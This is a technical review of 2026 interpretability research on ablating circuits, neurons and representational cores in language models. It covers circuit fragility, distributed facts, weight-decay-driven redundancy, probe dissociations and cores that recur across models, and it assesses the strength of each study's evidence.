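The condensed circuits describe models somewhat different from the originals. They chose the same answer as the original models on 96.5% of test prompts, but retraining raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 9%. Most of the circuits' edges had also ranked highly in the original models, so it is less likely that retraining created a new solution.

The results also depend on what replaces the cut signals. Senthil Kumar replaced each one with the signal from a matched prompt with a different answer. Under mean ablation instead, accuracy fell to zero for a 64-edge documentation circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge one in Llama-3.2-3B, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B kept an accuracy of 0.92. Circuits from the unmodified models were similarly fragile when they left out a comparable share of the edges. The small edge counts therefore measure how much a model needs when a similar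 prompt supplies everything else, and it would need more in isolation.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Changing a single neuron usually gives the same kind of null result. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They describe one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John of the Gospels.

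The neurons involved in a fact generally represented concepts related to it, so Shone and Dunlap consider facts readable even though they are distributed.

The number of neurons involved may also rise with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous blog post (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons the Gemma 3 models need per token to keep the loss within 2.9% of its normal value. The 270-million-parameter model needed about 14,000 (38% of its neurons), and the 27-billion-parameter model needed about 286,000 (22%). Those 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs, too many to test them all for backups.

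The post responds to *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. According to the post, the paper's sparsity figures come from a single model with 35 billion parameters. Each neuron may be easy to describe even if one prediction needs too many neurons for exhaustive ablation.

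### Why training can add redundancy

An experiment on very small networks suggests one reason for this duplication. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained two-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. These networks place the numbers around a circle and add them by rotation. They can use any of 26 rotation frequencies, and one is enough to do the task.

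At each stage of training, Schiffman looked for a core, a small set of directions that is both necessary and sufficient for the task. The core kept growing long after the networks had learned the task, from about 15 to 50 of the 128 dimensions. The number of dimensions needed to perform the task stayed about the same, but preventing the networks from performing it would have required removing more and more dimensions. By the end, the networks used nearly all the possible frequencies.

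The cause appears to be weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises the sum of the squared weights. One route with a strength of 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1. Ten routes with a strength of 0.1 each have the same total strength, but a total penalty of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. So once the network gets every answer right, weight decay favours spreading the computation over all the available routes. When Schiffman turned off weight decay after the networks had learned the task, the cores stayed compact.

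Large language models also train with weight decay, so the same pressure may act on them. It could be weaker, because their loss on ordinary text never gets close to zero, so the gradients from prediction errors continue to matter.

### Probe scores and next words

Probes still take little compute in large models, but a probe's accuracy in detecting a concept doesn't establish that the concept affects the model's output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tested this connection in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which have roughly 2 billion and 1 billion parameters. They used transcoders to split the MLPs' output into features. For each prompt, they built one graph of the features that contributed to the next token's score and another of those that contributed to a probe's score for a concept such as toxicity. They then removed features that appeared in only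 one graph, or in both.

The table shows results for two concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The score is the probe's average output, and "next token changed" is the share of prompts on which the model's top prediction changed.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
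| Those only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those in both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, this is a double dissociation. One removal lowers the probe's score but does not change the next token, while the other does the reverse. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern. The results for truthfulness were weaker. In Gemma, removing the probe's own features lowered the score by less than a third and changed a quarter of the next tokens. In Llama, the same removal did not change the score.

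A model can therefore detect that a text is toxic without that information determining its next word. In an example from Palit and colleagues, a harassment report quotes a toxic message, and the model then predicts the harmless word "removed". A high toxicity score on such a prompt shows that the model has detected the insult, but not that it is about to write one or that deleting the probe's features would change its output.

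Palit and colleagues go further and call the two kinds of machinery "computationally separable". That is too strong, because removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score even more than removing the probe's own features did, and it changed 38% of the next tokens. The way the features were selected also makes a dissociation likely, since features missing from the next token's graph are those the tracing method had already scored as unimportant for that token. The experiment usefully confirms those scores, but it does not test an unbiased sample of the concept's features.

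The measure of output is also coarse, because the top prediction can stay the same while its probability falls from 90% to 40%. A concept might also affect the text several words later, such as by making the model change the subject. A stronger test would remove the features throughout a long answer and compare the whole text.

### Selective and general damage

A larger model has more abilities that an ablation can damage by accident. Studies published in 2026 lesioned language models and compared their errors with those of people with aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. The studies reached different conclusions about whether the models reproduce human syndromes. A lesioned model that writes short, ungrammatical sentences may resemble a patient with Broca's aphasia, but a model with random damage might write the same way.

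Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing lesions that do the same amount of damage overall. If every such lesion lowers a grammar score by 30 points and a vocabulary score by 5, grammar is probably more fragile. A double dissociation, in which some lesions mainly lower the grammar score and others mainly lower the vocabulary score, would count against that explanation.

Senthil Kumar's random cuts give a simpler estimate of general damage. On subject–verb agreement, cutting random edges lowered accuracy from 0.74 to 0.62, while cutting the same number of edges in the circuit lowered it to 0.22. General damage could therefore account for about 12 points of the circuit cut's 52-point drop. On the other three tasks, random cuts lowered accuracy by at most 4 points.

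The score of 0.22 is also well below the 0.50 that guessing would give. The substitute signals came from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, so they pushed the model towards the wrong verb. In the name task, the substitutes came from a prompt with a third name, which favours neither answer, and accuracy fell to 0.52. Comparing the drops in accuracy across tasks would therefore be a poor way to decide which behaviour the ablation damaged most.

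### Bridges from sparse to dense models

Gao and colleagues tried to carry findings from a sparse model over to a dense one by training the sparse model alongside it. They connected the two with bridges, which are learned maps that translate each layer's activations in one model into those of the other. They also trained for correct output when a run starts in one model and continues in the other, which pushes the two models towards doing the same computation in the same order.

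A researcher can find a readable channel in the sparse model, change it, and apply a translated version of the change to the dense model. Gao and colleagues did this with the channel that records whether a string began with a single or double quote, and the dense model's prediction of the closing quote shifted in the expected direction.

This early result shows that the bridge can locate a concept in a dense model. It is weaker evidence that the dense model uses the same circuit. Two models that close strings correctly must both represent the type of quote, and a map between those representations could work even if the models computed them differently. Ablating the translated direction in the dense model, and checking that performance on other tasks doesn't drop, would be more informative. The dense models in these experiments were also small, and bridging to a much larger one would require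 a sparse model capable enough to match it.

### Cores that recur across models

Schiffman's other experiments cover the widest range of sizes, from one-layer networks to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. To find a core, he looks for directions along which the activations vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive. He then tests the core by deleting everything else, deleting only the core, or flipping its sign.

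The smallest networks had one layer and predicted sequences of four symbols. In each of three training runs, Schiffman found a core of three dimensions out of 64. Keeping only the core preserved accuracy, and deleting it reduced accuracy to chance. The cores pointed in almost unrelated directions in the three networks, but a change of coordinates made their contents match with a correlation of about 0.99. A concept may therefore be in different neurons or directions in another model, even if both models compute it in the same way.

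He then tested six pretrained models: three sizes of GPT-2 (124 to 774 million parameters), Llama-3.1 (8 billion), Gemma-2 (9 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion). For subject–verb agreement, one direction in a late layer was enough. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. For agreement, the AUC is the probability that the model prefers a plural verb more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one.

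| Treatment | Agreement, one direction | Choosing between two names, cores at two positions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the core | at least 0.91 | above 0.99 |
| Delete the core | at most 0.25 | 0.53–0.69 |
| Flip the core | at most 0.10 | below 0.07 |

Schiffman chose the direction by its effect on the scores of "is", "was", "are" and "were", which makes it less surprising that he found one such direction near the output. But when he flipped the direction while Llama-3.1 was writing freely, the model also confused "has" and "have". GPT-2 Medium wrote "that all men is created equal" but otherwise continued the sentence sensibly. This selective damage shows that a readable concept can drive generation, unlike most of the toxicity signal in Gemma.

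In the name task, a core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last word could control the answer, but deleting it left the behaviour largely intact. Performance fell towards chance only when Schiffman also deleted a core at the repeated name. As in the addition networks, disrupting the behaviour took more dimensions than performing it. The smallest cores that could perform the task had 6 to 51 dimensions in total, while the smallest whose removal disrupted it had 16 to 143.

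The link between the two cores also transferred between models. Schiffman fitted a matrix to predict how the core at the last word responds when the core at the repeated name changes. A model's own matrix explained 77% of this response on average. After he aligned two models' activations, a matrix from one model explained 60% of the response in the other. It explained none when he shuffled the alignment. This is good evidence that large models from different families share part of the computation as well as the concept.

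This comparison is weaker evidence that findings from small networks carry over to large ones, because the one- and two-layer networks did not learn the same tasks as the pretrained models. The two-layer agreement networks of Sharma and colleagues would allow a closer comparison. A researcher could extract the core for grammatical number from those networks and test whether it behaves like the one in Qwen2.5.

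### The largest models and longer answers

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Understanding what a neuron responds to would help researchers choose what to ablate, but it would not show which concepts a model needs for a particular behaviour.

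Most ablation experiments on larger models also use tasks with a one-word answer that the researcher knows in advance. Schiffman names open-ended reasoning and safety-critical behaviours as the next steps for his method. Models that reason in writing before they answer are harder to test, because if a researcher removes a concept from the activations at one position, the model may recover it by reading what it has already written. A test would have to block that route as well.
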